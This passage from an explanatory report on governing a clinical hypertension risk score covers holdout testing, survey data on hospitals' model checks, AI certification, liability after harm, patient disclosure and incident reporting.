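Any holdout should have an end date, ethics approval and a different set of patients each time. Everyone in it should still get usual care, including urgent action on a reading of 190/125. Patients should know about the holdout and be able to opt out, and staff should answer honestly if someone asks whether the software assessed them. The clinic can reduce the harm further by withholding only scores between 10% and 30%, although it then learns nothing about calibration above 30%. Doctors may also apply what they learn from flagged patients to everyone else, so even a holdout does not preserve care as it was before the score.

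### How many hospitals check their models

ASTP/ONC's 2024 survey has the latest American figures. The percentages are of hospitals that use predictive models within their electronic records.

| Check | At least some models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did no checks for accuracy, and about 5% said they did none for bias. The larger problem is that the person answering, typically the chief information officer, often did not know whether checks were done. If that person cannot find out whether anyone tests a model for bias, a nurse worried about the model probably cannot either.

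Reports on the 2023 survey gave lower figures. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of hospitals checked models for accuracy, and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reported that 44% checked for bias. These figures seem to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. ASTP/ONC's own 2023 figures on that measure were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, compared with 80% and 73% for hospitals that checked at least some models. The real improvement in a year was therefore in how many models hospitals checked, rather than in how many hospitals checked any.

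Even the 2024 figures may overstate how thoroughly hospitals check their models, since only 51% of those invited responded and a "yes" could mean anything from a full validation to a brief look at a dashboard. The survey also covers hospitals rather than general practice, where much hypertension care takes place.

### Certification and small clinics

The main American guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It advises organisations to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than they check administrative tools, and to keep the board informed, but it offers no method for choosing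 an action threshold.

A voluntary certification from the Joint Commission followed in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation can apply and that the programme does not certify individual products. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for overseeing AI, but its hypertension score could still have a badly chosen threshold. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, became the first certified health system in July (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). URAC, another accreditor, gave its first healthcare AI accreditations to three companies in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

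The programme is too new for anyone to know whether it makes patients safer, and the work could be hard for small clinics. Joint Commission leaders say they designed it for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). But CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) lists limited IT, stretched compliance teams, staff turnover and little bargaining power with suppliers among the obstacles at community health centres. A practice with three doctors cannot copy Bryan Health, a health system where, according to Joyce and colleagues, five specialist groups have each written a 12-question assessment for new AI tools.

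The objection is strong against hospital-style committees but weaker against the basics, which are a named owner, a threshold record, a working way to turn the model off and someone who counts the flags. CHAI's materials are free, and CHAI suggests that clinics explore shared services, so a network could supply the safety officer and analysts. A practice that cannot manage the basics is better off recalling patients by their last blood pressure reading.

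England has relied on formal standards instead, with poor results so far. In the survey that BMJ Group described, 70% of digital products had no documented safety assurance, and nobody routinely enforces the standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that organisations must currently "have regard to" the standards, but that recent laws allow future versions to impose stricter duties, including on suppliers. The review's focus groups wanted to keep mandatory standards but found gaps in how the current ones cover AI and monitoring after launch.

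### Responsibility when a patient is harmed

In American and English negligence law, the main question is usually whether a clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard. Following or overriding a score doesn't settle that question. If a doctor dismisses a flag because a week of home readings was normal, and the patient later has a stroke, a short note of the readings would make the decision fairly easy to defend. A doctor who adds a drug because of a flag, without measuring anything, is in a much weaker position if the patient faints and breaks a hip, especially if the threshold record prohibits that use.

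Responsibility may shift to the clinic or the supplier if the doctor followed a reasonable protocol but the software used the wrong patient's cholesterol. The EU's revised product liability directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Contracts can also divide the cost of claims, but a small clinic has little power to negotiate how.

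Pulse reported that after the QRISK2 error, British GPs asked who would be responsible if a patient had a side effect from a statin prescribed because of a wrong score. The response to the error only partly settled this question. TPP, the software company, funded the reviews, while practices had to declare that they had taken appropriate action and addressed any risk from the error. According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgical society's white paper, good governance lowers the risk of harm but may not resolve who is liable for it.

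The invented clinic accepted some missed cases when it chose its threshold. At 10%, its score misses 200 of 1,000 people with uncontrolled pressure. The threshold record can show that the committee weighed these missed cases against 2,700 needless flags. A claimant's lawyer could also use the record, for instance if it shows that managers knew staff could not keep up. The clinic should still keep it, because without it neither the committee nor a court can tell whether the missed cases were a deliberate trade-off or an oversight.

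Fear of blame can also change the threshold in practice. If doctors must justify every override but can accept a flag with one click, they will probably accept flags they doubt. Ngwu recommends documentation in proportion to clinical risk. A clinic might let doctors decline a home monitor at a score of 12% without giving a reason, but require a reason for taking no action on a reading of 190/125.

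### What patients should know

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise organisations to notify patients, when appropriate, if AI directly affects their care, and to seek consent where relevant. Hackensack Meridian Health tells patients that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care. Inviting questions is a reasonable minimum, but it depends on patients suspecting that software was involved.

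For home monitoring, a general notice and a brief explanation in the invitation should be enough: "A computer program that checks records suggests your blood pressure may be too high. It is wrong about three times in four, so we would like you to measure it at home before we change anything." If a score contributes to a decision about a drug, the doctor should explain the score's role during the consultation, along with the drug's benefits and harms for that patient.

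Disclosure also helps the clinic find errors. Patients and families are often the first to notice an error but, as Joyce and colleagues point out, they seldom know an AI tool was involved. In the American alert trial, the patient who spotted an unfamiliar drug could do so because the order appeared on the visit summary.

If a score turns out to be wrong, the clinic should tell affected patients their corrected risk and offer to revise their treatment, as NHS England required after the QRISK2 error. The clinic also has to discourage patients from stopping their medicines on their own. One GP leader told Pulse that patients might stop their statins on hearing that the calculator was faulty, and the MHRA advised people to keep taking prescribed medicines in the meantime.

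### Reporting incidents

Duke Health, in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report form instead of building a separate system. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer, a member of the AI governance team, and the tool's clinical and technical owners join the usual investigation. Duke counts near misses as well as injuries. For a hypertension score, a near miss might be a pharmacist catching a drug order for the wrong patient.

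Reporting errors outside the organisation can reveal faults too rare for one clinic to recognise, as the QRISK2 error was. American clinics can report confidentially to a patient safety organisation, and to the FDA if the software is a regulated device. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). In Britain, the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme takes reports about medical devices.

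Voluntary reports will still miss most of the harm from a threshold, because nobody recognises a patient's fall at home as a software error. Each month, the data team can list patients admitted with a fall, faint or kidney injury within 90 days of a drug change that followed a flag. A second list should show unflagged patients who had a stroke or a hypertensive crisis. Most of these events will have nothing to do with the score, so the safety officer has to read the records to find those that do.
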